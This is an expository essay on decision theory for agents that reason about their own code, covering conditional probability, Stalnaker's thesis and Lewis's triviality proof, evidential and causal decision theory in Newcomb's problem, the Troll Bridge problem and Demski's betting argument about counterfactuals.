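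Her reply explains why a program that goes right probably has different code, but not why the rewards in that program's world should matter to an agent in this one. Demski said her explanation made the approach more plausible to him, but he still expected it to fail on his example. The agent reasons from its choice back to its code, from the code to the world that produced it, and from that world to the reward. Bob reasoned in much the same way when he inferred from a Maserati that Charlie could afford a hotel.

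One reader suggested changing as little as possible, by supposing that the code is identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her approach. In Demski's example, you could suppose that a copying error changed one line of the program and left the rewards alone, so the reward for going right would still be 5. Such an error is at least possible, unlike a change to arithmetic. In Newcomb's problem, though, you would also have to say whether the error happened before or after the predictor read the code. The agent should take only the closed box if it happened before, and both boxes if it happened after.

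## Conditional probability in place of a conditional

Taylor expected that letting the source code vary would have a lot in common with evidential decision theory. An agent that follows that theory considers only the possibilities in which it takes a given action, and works out how its credence divides among the outcomes there. It doesn't use counterfactuals, so it doesn't have to say which world is nearest or rank impossible worlds.

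### Supposing that A is true

In 1929 Frank Ramsey suggested that when two people argue about "if A, will C?" and neither knows whether A is true, they add A hypothetically to what they know and then argue about C. He described this as fixing their degrees of belief in C given A. Ernest Adams built a theory on this idea in the 1960s and 1970s, and Dorothy Edgington has defended a version of it. On their view, accepting "if A, C" means having a high credence in C on the supposition that A is true. They don't think such a conditional is true or false, so for them it can't be vacuously true.

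Suppose you are 80% sure that a wire is live, and there is a 5% chance that you will touch it, whether or not it is live.

| | Probability of the material conditional | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| If you touch it, you get a shock | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| If you touch it, you feel nothing | 0.96 | 0.2 |

Unlike the material conditionals, the conditional probabilities depend only on the cases in which you touch the wire, and they add up to 1. So conditional probability passes the first two tests from the first section, as long as the agent gives the action a nonzero probability.

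### Stalnaker's thesis and Lewis's proof

It would be convenient if "if A, C" were also an ordinary statement, which a program could store and combine with others. In 1970 Stalnaker proposed that it is one, and that its probability is always the conditional probability:

P(A > C) = P(C given A), whenever P(A) is above zero

Here A > C is the statement "if A, then C", which is true in some possible worlds and false in others. In 1976 Lewis proved that the thesis can't hold in general. He assumed that you have ruled out neither "A and C" nor "A and not C", and that the thesis still holds for your credences after you learn something new.

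1. P(A > C) = P(A > C given C) × P(C) + P(A > C given not C) × P(not C). (This is true of any statement.)
2. P(A > C given C) is your credence in A > C after you learn C. By the thesis, it equals your new credence in C given A, which is 1 because you are now certain of C.
3. In the same way, P(A > C given not C) is 0.
4. So P(A > C) = P(C).

Boylan and Mandelkern's *Triviality and Tenability* uses the example "if the car crashes, the airbag will go off". Suppose the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing today, and the airbag has a 99% chance of going off in a crash and never goes off otherwise. The conditional probability is 0.99, but the chance that the airbag goes off today is about 0.001. According to the proof, these two numbers should be equal.

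Another argument needs only one piece of evidence. Suppose you learn that at least one of A and A > C is true. This rules out only worlds where both are false. Because A is false in those worlds, the probability of C given A doesn't change. But the probability of A > C goes up, so if the two probabilities were equal before, they no longer are.

These proofs show that no single statement with a fixed meaning can have a probability that equals the conditional probability whatever you learn. They don't count against conditional probability itself, or against Adams and Edgington, who deny that there is such a statement. Boylan and Mandelkern develop a way to avoid this result by letting the meaning of "if" change with the speaker's evidence. Step 2 then fails, because after you learn C, the thesis holds for a different conditional from the one you started with.

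Even then, the thesis has trouble with conditionals inside longer sentences. Suppose that before the 1980 US presidential election you gave Reagan a 70% chance of winning, Carter 25% and Anderson 5%. "Either Carter will win or, if Reagan doesn't, Anderson will" sounds almost certainly true. But the chance of Anderson winning given that Reagan loses is 5/30, or about 17%, so the whole sentence should have a probability of at most 25% + 17% = 42%.

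A program can avoid these problems by storing its credences in combinations of facts and calculating conditional probabilities from them as ratios when needed. It shouldn't store "if A, C" as another fact with its own credence of 0.99 to update.

An agent still has a problem when it chooses a plan such as "if it rains, I take an umbrella" and wants to suppose that it follows the plan. Say rain and taking an umbrella are independent and each has a probability of one half. If the agent updates on the material conditional, it rules out one of four equally likely cases, rain without an umbrella. The chance of rain then drops to one third, even though the plan has no effect on the weather. *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant, 2017) defines another way to update that leaves the chance of rain at one half. But Garrabrant points out that the agent then believes its plan can never affect what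 it observes, which seems wrong if a predictor has read the plan and decides what to show the agent.

### Choosing the best news

Evidential decision theory reads "P(S if A)" in the expected utility formula as the conditional probability of S given A. The result, V(A), measures how good the news would be that the agent has chosen A. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, this gives:

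Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the agent takes only the closed box. It would do the same with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Fusco's *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* gives an example in which learning that something happened differs from making it happen. Coins A and B come from the same factory. Either both land heads 90% of the time or both land heads 10% of the time, and you think these are equally likely. If you flip coin A and it lands heads, you should be 90% sure that the coins favour heads, so your credence that B will land heads should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if you place coin A on the table heads up, you learn nothing about the bias, so your credence that B will land heads should stay at 0.5.

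An evidential agent can get this right by conditioning on "I place coin A heads up", but it will get the wrong answer if its model records only that coin A shows heads. So the method depends on describing the action in enough detail.

Whether conditional probability gives good advice also depends on what the agent knows about itself. People who see a therapist are more likely than others to be anxious, but that is no reason to avoid therapists. Evidentialists usually reply that you already know how anxious you feel, and once you take that into account, booking an appointment is no further evidence of anxiety. A program that can't inspect its own motives can't use this reply.

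### Actions with probability zero

Conditional probability gives 0/0 for an action that the agent is certain it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian agent is especially likely to have this problem. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that follows it perfectly and knows its own deterministic code and input is already certain what it will do.

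If a programmer avoids the division error by making the agent skip any action with an undefined value, the agent will do whatever it already expected to do, even if that is taking the $5.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids the error by assumption. Its agents predict both their actions and their observations, and must give nonzero probability to every finite sequence of them. Including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. The ratio is then always defined, but it isn't always sensible.

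### Why a little doubt doesn't help

Real hardware sometimes fails, so a program could reasonably keep a little doubt about what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left. A cosmic ray might damage its circuits and make it go right, but the damage would have many other bad effects.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that going left pays 5, and going right pays 10 if the circuits are sound and −100 if they are damaged. The agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that it goes right with sound circuits, and a one in a million chance that it goes right with damaged ones. Given that it goes right, damage is therefore 1,000 times as likely as sound circuits:

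V(right) = (1/1,001) × 10 + (1,000/1,001) × (−100) ≈ −99.9

So the agent goes left and gets 5, although its circuits are undamaged and going right would have got it 10. The arithmetic is correct, and an agent of this kind that was seen going right would probably be damaged. But the conditional is bad advice for the same reason as Bob's conditional about the Maserati. Under an intervention that changed the action and left the circuits alone, going right would have a value of about 10.

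The mistake also sustains itself, because the agent's low rating of going right keeps it from going right on purpose, and the rating stays low because it almost never does. The agent would prefer going right only if it thought itself more than 21 times as likely to go right with sound circuits as with damaged ones. A self-test could help, but even if it passed all sound circuits, it would have to pass fewer than about one in 21,000 of the damaged circuits that make the agent go right.

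Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy look best to it and that its experience never contradicts. For example, an agent that always goes left can believe that going right would be a sign that it lives in a terrible world, and because it never goes right, it never finds out otherwise.

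### Forcing the agent to explore

An obvious remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability, epsilon. If epsilon is 1% and there are two actions, the agent goes right with sound circuits at least about 0.5% of the time. Damage then hardly affects the value of going right, which is about 9.98.

This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which the agent takes a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This is similar to the chicken rule, but it is triggered by high confidence instead of proof.

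They also give a case in which exploration misleads the agent. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not think it worth punishing. The agent could then conclude that stealing is beneficial. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and wouldn't hire it.

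The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor can forecast the agent's usual choice but not its random experiments. While the agent usually takes only the closed box, its experiments with both boxes nearly always pay $1,001,000, so it learns to take both. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, and the agent nearly always gets $1,000. Its experiments with one box now pay nothing, so it doesn't switch back. The agent still uses conditional probability, but exploration has broken the link between choice and prediction that favored one-boxing.

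Exploring can also be dangerous. According to Meulemans and colleagues, some exploration methods guarantee that an agent's policy eventually becomes optimal but may also incapacitate the agent. The guarantee still holds in that case, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything, such as a robot that has driven off a cliff to see what would happen.

### Conditional probability without division

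Another remedy is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper gave axioms that treat it as basic, and Hájek argues that it should be treated that way. For example, a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting the exact centre of a board, but the probability that an unrelated coin lands heads, given that the dart hits the centre, is clearly still one half.

Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that decision theory needs a probability for each state of the world given each action available to the agent. If conditional probability is basic, an agent can be certain that it will take the $5 and still assign probability 1 to getting $10 given that it takes the $10.

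But Popper's axioms also allow the agent to give a probability of 1 to "I get nothing" given that it takes the $10. The agent's other credences determine what is likely given an action only when that action has nonzero probability. Otherwise, somebody has to supply the answer. The axioms assign everything a probability of 1 given a contradiction. If the agent treats "this program outputs 10" as contradicting arithmetic, the problem of vacuous truth returns, because both payoffs are certain given that output.

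Meulemans and colleagues fill in the missing values by taking limits. In one example, two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent gives a tiny probability to both copies defecting and the rest to both cooperating. However small that probability is, the agent is certain that its copy defects, given that it defects itself. If we keep this conditional probability at 1 as the probability of defecting shrinks to zero, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

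However, we could just as well start with an agent that gives the tiny probability to defecting alone. In the limit, this agent is also certain that both will cooperate, but it values defecting at 3. So the value an agent assigns to an action it is certain not to take depends on which kind of doubt we imagine it starting with. In the damaged-circuit example, if we shrink both probabilities to zero and keep damage 1,000 times as likely as sound circuits, going right is still worth −99.9.

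### When an agent updates on its own choice

The possible-worlds conditional and conditional probability are connected, even though they give different advice in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper proved that your credence in "if A were so, S would be", given that A is true, equals your credence in S given A. Fusco develops this result in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. The proof assumes that A and "if A were so, S would be" together imply S. It also assumes conditional excluded middle, which says that either S would be true if A were true, or S would be false if A were true.

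1. Suppose A and S are both true. Then "if A were so, S would be false" can't be true, because together with A it would imply that S is false. By conditional excluded middle, "if A were so, S would be" is true.
2. Suppose A is true and S is false. Then "if A were so, S would be" is false, because together with A it would imply S.
3. So in every world where A is true, the conditional is true exactly when S is.
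4. Given A, the conditional and S therefore have the same probability.

Fusco points out that the proof doesn't need conditional excluded middle. It only needs the nearest A-world to be the actual one when A is true, so it also works for Lewis's conditional. She shows that it works for Lewis's conditionals about chances too.

Suppose a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem is 50% sure that the closed box is full. Under Gibbard and Harper's formula, taking only that box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If the agent instead values each choice using the credences it would have after learning that it had made that choice, the figures become $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in evidential decision theory.

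Andy Egan has argued for using these later credences. In one of his cases, Mary wants to shoot a dictator, but only if she will hit him. A brain lesion causes both murderous urges and bad aim. Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion and would hit him. But if she did shoot, that would suggest she has the lesion and will miss. Egan thinks she should take this into account and not shoot. He also thinks you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Fusco argues that, on the standard theories of conditionals, his reasoning leads to taking one box.

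The result applies only if the program values each action using the credences that go with that action. If it instead decides on the closed box, updates on that decision, and then compares both choices using the same new credences, it will be 99% sure that the box is full. Gibbard and Harper's formula then values taking the closed box alone at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so the program switches to taking both boxes. Updating on its own decision is therefore not enough to make a program stick with one box.

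Fusco suggests that a causal decision theorist could reject the usual rule for updating and hold instead that an agent's credences after acting should match the chances it expected the action to bring about. But this seems to have a bad result in Newcomb's problem. The agent began 50% sure that the closed box was full and didn't think its choice would affect that, so it stays at 50% after taking only that box. It would then accept any price over 50 cents for a bet that pays the buyer $1 if the box is full, and it would have to pay out 99% of the time.

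### Agents that predict their own actions

These questions matter for sequence models, such as the language models behind chatbots, because they learn to predict what comes next in a sequence. When a model acts, its outputs become part of the sequence, and it may treat them as evidence. In 2021 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind called the resulting mistakes "auto-suggestive delusions".

Suppose a model learns from an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always picks that one. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and, because the expert's picks were always right, becomes certain that the prize is there, though it is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions, so that its credence that the prize is in the box it picked stays at one half.

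This looks like a strong argument against evidential reasoning, but I think the fault lies in the data rather than the theory.

The expert's picks were evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was, but the model's own picks aren't. An agent with accurate credences about its own choices would also stay at one half. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice is correlated with the prediction.

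More recent work studies idealised agents that no computer could run. The best known, AIXI, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it is learning about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations as one sequence, so each action also changes its beliefs about the environment.

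Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. They prove that joint AIXI never learns it for some sequences of actions. No program could generate those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce one. They also show that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes.

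Meulemans and colleagues also have their agents treat actions as evidence. They chose conditional probability over interventions partly because it allows more cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, and neither knows that the other is a copy. With the payoffs given above, an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy.

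Say each agent starts out 10% sure that the other is its copy. Both defect at first, but because they are identical they always make the same move, and every match is further evidence that they are copies. They switch to cooperation, and keep cooperating, once they think an unrelated player would have had less than a one in nine chance of defecting in every round so far. If they think an unrelated player has at least a one in nine chance of defecting forever, they never cooperate.

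An agent that doesn't treat its actions as evidence can also end up cooperating if it starts with enough credence in the false hypothesis that its move causes the other player to copy it. So you can't tell from cooperation alone whether an agent is treating its actions as evidence or is mistaken about what they cause.

The same caution applies to tests of language models. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues gave models from several companies questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions had uncontroversial answers, and decision theorists disagree about the others. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. But a model that recommends one box may be repeating arguments from its training data, and it might reason differently when it has to act.

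## The Troll Bridge problem, a test for proof and for conditional probability

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10. Abram Demski describes this problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The problem grew out of the example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where action 1 yields 10 only if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. A proof-based agent and an agent that uses conditional probability both become certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, so neither crosses.

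### The agent proves that the bridge will blow up

In the version for a proof-based agent, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA, the system the agent uses for its proofs.

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross: return 10
    otherwise: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross ⊃ U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay ⊃ U() = 10": return stay
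    if PA proves "A() = cross ⊃ U() = 0": return cross
    otherwise: return stay
```

This agent looks for the best outcome first, which was enough to get the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. Let D be the sentence "A() = cross ⊃ U() = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves D, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. Either of these, together with D, implies that the agent doesn't cross, because U can't return two different numbers. So PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
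4. PA therefore also proves, vacuously, that crossing pays 10. This makes the agent's first check succeed. PA can confirm that it succeeds, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and U returns −10.
7. So if PA proves D, then D is true. PA can follow all of this reasoning, so it proves "if D is provable, then D".
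8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing pays 10 or 0, so the agent stays. (Demski applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. Dropping that supposition first, as in step 7, gives the same result.)

In step 7, PA gets from "D is provable" to D only by working through what the agent and the troll would do. The step is easy to misread as assuming that whatever PA proves is true. *pitfalls with proofs* (2022) retells the argument with a robot called Rob, and its author had to correct an early explanation and deny making that assumption.

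### The same result with probabilities

You might expect an agent that can weigh risks to do better. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 to everything it can prove and probability 0 to everything it can refute. It follows these rules in order:

1. If the probability that it crosses is 0, it crosses.
2. If the probability that it stays is 0, it stays.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

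Rules 1 and 2 are a version of the chicken rule, and they keep the agent from dividing by zero. This time the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of rule 1. D is again the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", read as a material conditional.

1. Suppose that D is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent gives D probability 1. If it also gives crossing a positive probability, then it is certain of getting −10 given that it crosses. Staying is worth 0, so rule 3 would make it stay.
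3. It must therefore have crossed because of rule 1, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if D is provable, D is true. The agent's logic can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem D is provable.

The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays. It gives crossing some probability, but only in cases where rule 1 made it cross, which are cases where its reasoning has broken down.

A sensible agent that thinks there is a 1% chance its logic is inconsistent would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. Demski's agent stays however small this chance is, and would stay even if the explosion's utility were only −0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses.

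The argument doesn't depend much on the details of the agent. If you change the agent so that it crosses when the two actions are equally good, Demski changes the troll so that it also punishes crossing for that reason, and the proof goes through as before. The agent also doesn't have to know every logical truth. It only has to give probability 1 to the proofs it finds, and to find this one eventually. Demski says the same thing happens to an agent that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such an agent might cross safely many times, collect 10 each time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. (He leaves out the proof for this case.)

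### Why the chicken rule and exploration don't help

The chicken rule solved the five-and-ten problem by stopping the agent from proving that it wouldn't take the $10. Here it is part of the problem. In both proofs, the chicken rule, or its implicit form in the proof-based agent's search, is the reason the agent might cross even after proving that crossing is bad, and the troll punishes crossing for that reason.

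Forced exploration has the same problem. Demski points out that the chicken rule turns into exploration if we change its trigger step by step, from a proof that the agent won't take an action to a probability of 0 that it will, then to any probability below epsilon, and finally to chance. None of these triggers is a good reason to cross, so the troll also blows up the bridge when an exploring agent crosses at random.

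If such an agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and crosses anyway, it must be exploring or using the chicken rule. Either way the bridge blows up, so Löb's theorem applies again. Experience doesn't correct the agent either, because it now crosses only when it explores, and each time it gets the −10 it expected.

Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs from the five-and-ten problem, which Demski thinks are much more common than anything like a troll.

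A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards and doesn't prove anything about itself, can also end up never crossing if the troll punishes exploration. But if it starts out believing that crossing is good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge problem, because the result depends on the agent's starting beliefs. The troll could defeat every such agent by punishing any crossing that isn't backed by a record of safe crossings. But then no agent could build up that record, so staying would be sensible.

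### Is staying a mistake?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane. As in the example behind the problem, crossing would mean that the agent had proved its own logic consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can do that, so the bridge would blow up. An engineer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude the same.

Demski agrees that a proof-based agent can't be expected to cross, since it acts only on proof and can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But he objects that the agent is certain crossing would lead to disaster, when it should be unsure what would happen, and that it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

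He compares this to chess. To judge a move, you have to work out what it leads to without assuming that only a fool would play it and that you would therefore play badly afterward. Otherwise you might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, which it does only because you avoid it.

The engineer's conclusion doesn't justify the agent's choice, because she is predicting while the agent is choosing. In the damaged-circuits example in the previous section, a good prediction also failed to be good advice. But there, the agent's low estimate of going right depended on how likely it thought damage was. In Troll Bridge the agent reaches its conclusion whatever it believed beforehand, and in the probabilistic version staying seems clearly mistaken. A program containing only the instruction "cross" would get 10 from either troll, as long as PA is consistent.

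The problem could still be called unfair, because the troll was designed to punish this kind of agent. One reader also doubted that it matters for real agents, whose beliefs are never perfectly consistent. Demski replies that the argument applies to any agent whose expectations respect logic, not just to agents that act only on proofs. He also says that he isn't very worried about trolls and uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals. It works well enough as a test, because a theory that gives an agent false certainty about a bridge could do the same in a more realistic situation.

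### The step that a causal conditional rejects

Both proofs depend on the agent refusing to cross once it has proved D, unless something has gone wrong with it. An agent that uses a possible-worlds or causal conditional doesn't have to refuse. It crosses if it expects that it *would* get more by crossing, and it can still expect this after proving the material conditional D.

Suppose such an agent proved D and crossed anyway. In the probabilistic version, it would have crossed because crossing looked good, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. In the PA version, PA could prove that the agent crosses and, from D, that the bridge blows up. PA would therefore prove its own inconsistency. But a system can prove this falsely without being inconsistent, so the bridge could still stand. "D is provable" doesn't imply D in either version, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove D.

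An intervention gives a sensible value for crossing. You set the agent's action to "cross" and leave its reasoning and the rest of arithmetic alone. If the agent is 99% sure that PA is consistent, crossing is worth 9.8. (For a program with a fixed output, you would again need impossible worlds or an intervention on the output.)

To use this conditional, the agent has to believe that its logic would be just as sound if it crossed as it is now. It also has to believe, more oddly, that it might cross even after proving that crossing leads to disaster. It never has to act on that second belief, because the proof of disaster works only if the agent would refuse to cross after finding it.

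Eisenstat originally took the problem as an argument for causal decision theory in a broad sense, meaning any theory that uses counterfactuals to choose. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski explains that he resisted this for a long time because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals were. He later realized that Eisenstat wasn't asking for that. Probability theory requires your probabilities to be consistent with each other but leaves open what you believe about the weather, and a theory of counterfactuals could likewise require only consistency. The one basic rule for counterfactuals might be that if B is true, and A would be true if B were, then A is true.

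Demski thinks this is too permissive because it allows an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He supports this objection with an argument about betting.

### Demski's betting argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Demski argues that you can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations.

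In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a causal decision theorist who is 50% sure of taking only the closed box is also 50% sure that the box is full. Taking only that box is therefore worth $500,000 counterfactually and $990,000 conditionally, as in the previous section. A bookmaker offers the agent a bet that applies only if it takes the closed box alone. The agent then wins $500 if the box is full and loses $500 if it is empty.

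Before choosing, the agent values this bet at 0.5 × (0.99 × $500 − 0.01 × $500) = $245, so it pays $2 for it. When it is time to choose, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $1. If the agent considers taking only the closed box, its counterfactual credence that the box is full is still 50%, so it values the bet at $0 and should sell. If it considers taking both boxes, the bet won't apply, so it should also sell. The agent therefore sells the bet whichever option it chooses, and loses $1.

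The argument has five premises:

1. Before it chooses, the agent gives a positive probability to the action whose two expectations differ.
2. It values bets about its coming choice by its ordinary credences.
3. When it chooses, it values the bet by its counterfactual expectations.
4. The bets don't change anything else about the problem.
5. It is irrational to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

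The premise that the action has positive probability is the weakest point. A causal decision theorist can work out that it will take both boxes, and if it is certain of that, the bet is worth nothing and it won't buy. If it is 99% sure, a bet of the same kind, adjusted to its new expectations, is worth only about $9.70. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, accepts that the loss shrinks in proportion to the probability of the action. Demski answers that realistic agents are rarely certain what they will do, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents who might not follow it. Levi and Spohn would reject the premise, since they think a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own actions.

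The source of the probability also matters. Suppose the agent takes only the closed box when a random exploration step forces it to, and that step doesn't let it sell the bet. The agent then keeps the bet in exactly the cases where the bet usually wins, so it no longer faces a sure loss.

The premises about how the agent values the bet seem fair. Buying the bet early doesn't affect what is in the box, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to depart from its ordinary credences. Selling the bet back is part of the final choice, so the agent's usual rule for choices applies.

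A bet on your own choice can give you a new reason to make that choice, which would violate the fourth premise. Keeping the stakes small usually avoids this problem. In the example, the bet has no counterfactual value when the agent chooses, so it gives the agent no reason to switch.

The bookmaker can guarantee a loss only if the agent doesn't know about the second offer or doesn't look ahead. Otherwise the agent could see that it would later sell for $1, and refuse to pay $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, avoid this objection with a case in which an agent using causal decision theory loses money in expectation on a single choice. They then extend the case to a Dutch book over time. But Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case with several choices where agents using evidential decision theory predictably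 do worse than those using causal decision theory, and notes that such cases exist for almost any pair of theories.

So the argument is a serious challenge for an agent that is unsure whether it will take one box and can sell its bets either way. It doesn't cover actions that the agent is certain it won't take, which are the ones a program that knows its own output most needs help reasoning about.

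### Equal, but not calculated from each other

If the betting argument is right, counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal. But an agent that calculates its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones fails Troll Bridge. Demski proposes that the two should agree in real situations but be allowed to differ in hypothetical ones.

His simplest example is an agent whose counterfactual expectations happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If it proved D, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation would still be 10, so it would cross for a good reason and get 10. The Löb argument therefore fails, the agent never proves D, and its conditional expectation can also be 10. Nobody can Dutch-book the agent, because the two expectations never actually differ.

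A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski thinks this would be an impossible problem rather than a fair test, because the troll would punish everyone who doesn't choose like an evidential decision theorist, and evidential decision theorists don't cross.

One reader had a better objection. Suppose the counterfactuals come from some system X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If reasoning in X works much as it does in PA, you can repeat the original proof inside X. To block the proof, X has to leave out some inference that PA allows, and nobody has said which inference is the mistake. Demski called this a serious concern, but replied that X can be very weak, since counterfactuals about a program's output may have to violate logic anyway. A weak enough X does block the proof, but it is then less clear why anyone should trust X's counterfactuals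 about crossing.

### What Demski had not yet built

The same reader objected that an agent can't just start out believing that crossing yields 10. Demski agrees that the agent should learn this from experience, but he wrote in 2021 that he hadn't yet constructed a theory of how it could. Such a theory needs rules strict enough to make counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones over time, but loose enough that a proof of D doesn't determine what the agent expects from crossing.

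He uses a small, repeated Newcomb problem to show how the permissive theory fails. The predictor is perfect, the open box holds $1, and the closed box may hold $10. Suppose the agent mostly believes that its choice doesn't affect the closed box. One day it takes only the closed box, as an experiment, and gets $10. It concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never sees what would have happened if it had, so nothing corrects this belief, and it may never learn that taking both boxes pays $1.

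A possible fix is to have the agent learn from conditional contracts, bets that are refunded if the agent doesn't take the action. The mistaken bet on $11 would then be cancelled instead of winning. You can usually build such a contract from ordinary bets, but then a proof of D fixes its price and the Troll Bridge problem returns. Demski wants a contract that can't be split into ordinary bets and that pays out only on what actually happens. Then, if crossing never goes badly, nobody makes money by betting that it will, even with a proof.

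This means giving up the ratio formula for conditional probability even where the formula works. That goes further than Popper or Hájek, who mainly wanted to cover cases of probability zero. Demski admitted that the contract sounded like "a huge hack". He also expected the agent to need the chicken rule again, but thought it could still pass the test because it might cross to get the contract's value.

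In a later comment on the same post, a reader reported having a fairly simple theory of counterfactuals under which the agent crosses the bridge and the two kinds of expectation stay consistent with each other. The reader hadn't fully formalised the theory and had no account of how an agent would learn. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up another question from Demski's 2021 list, about when an agent will keep its properties over time instead of changing itself into a different kind of agent. They sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory.
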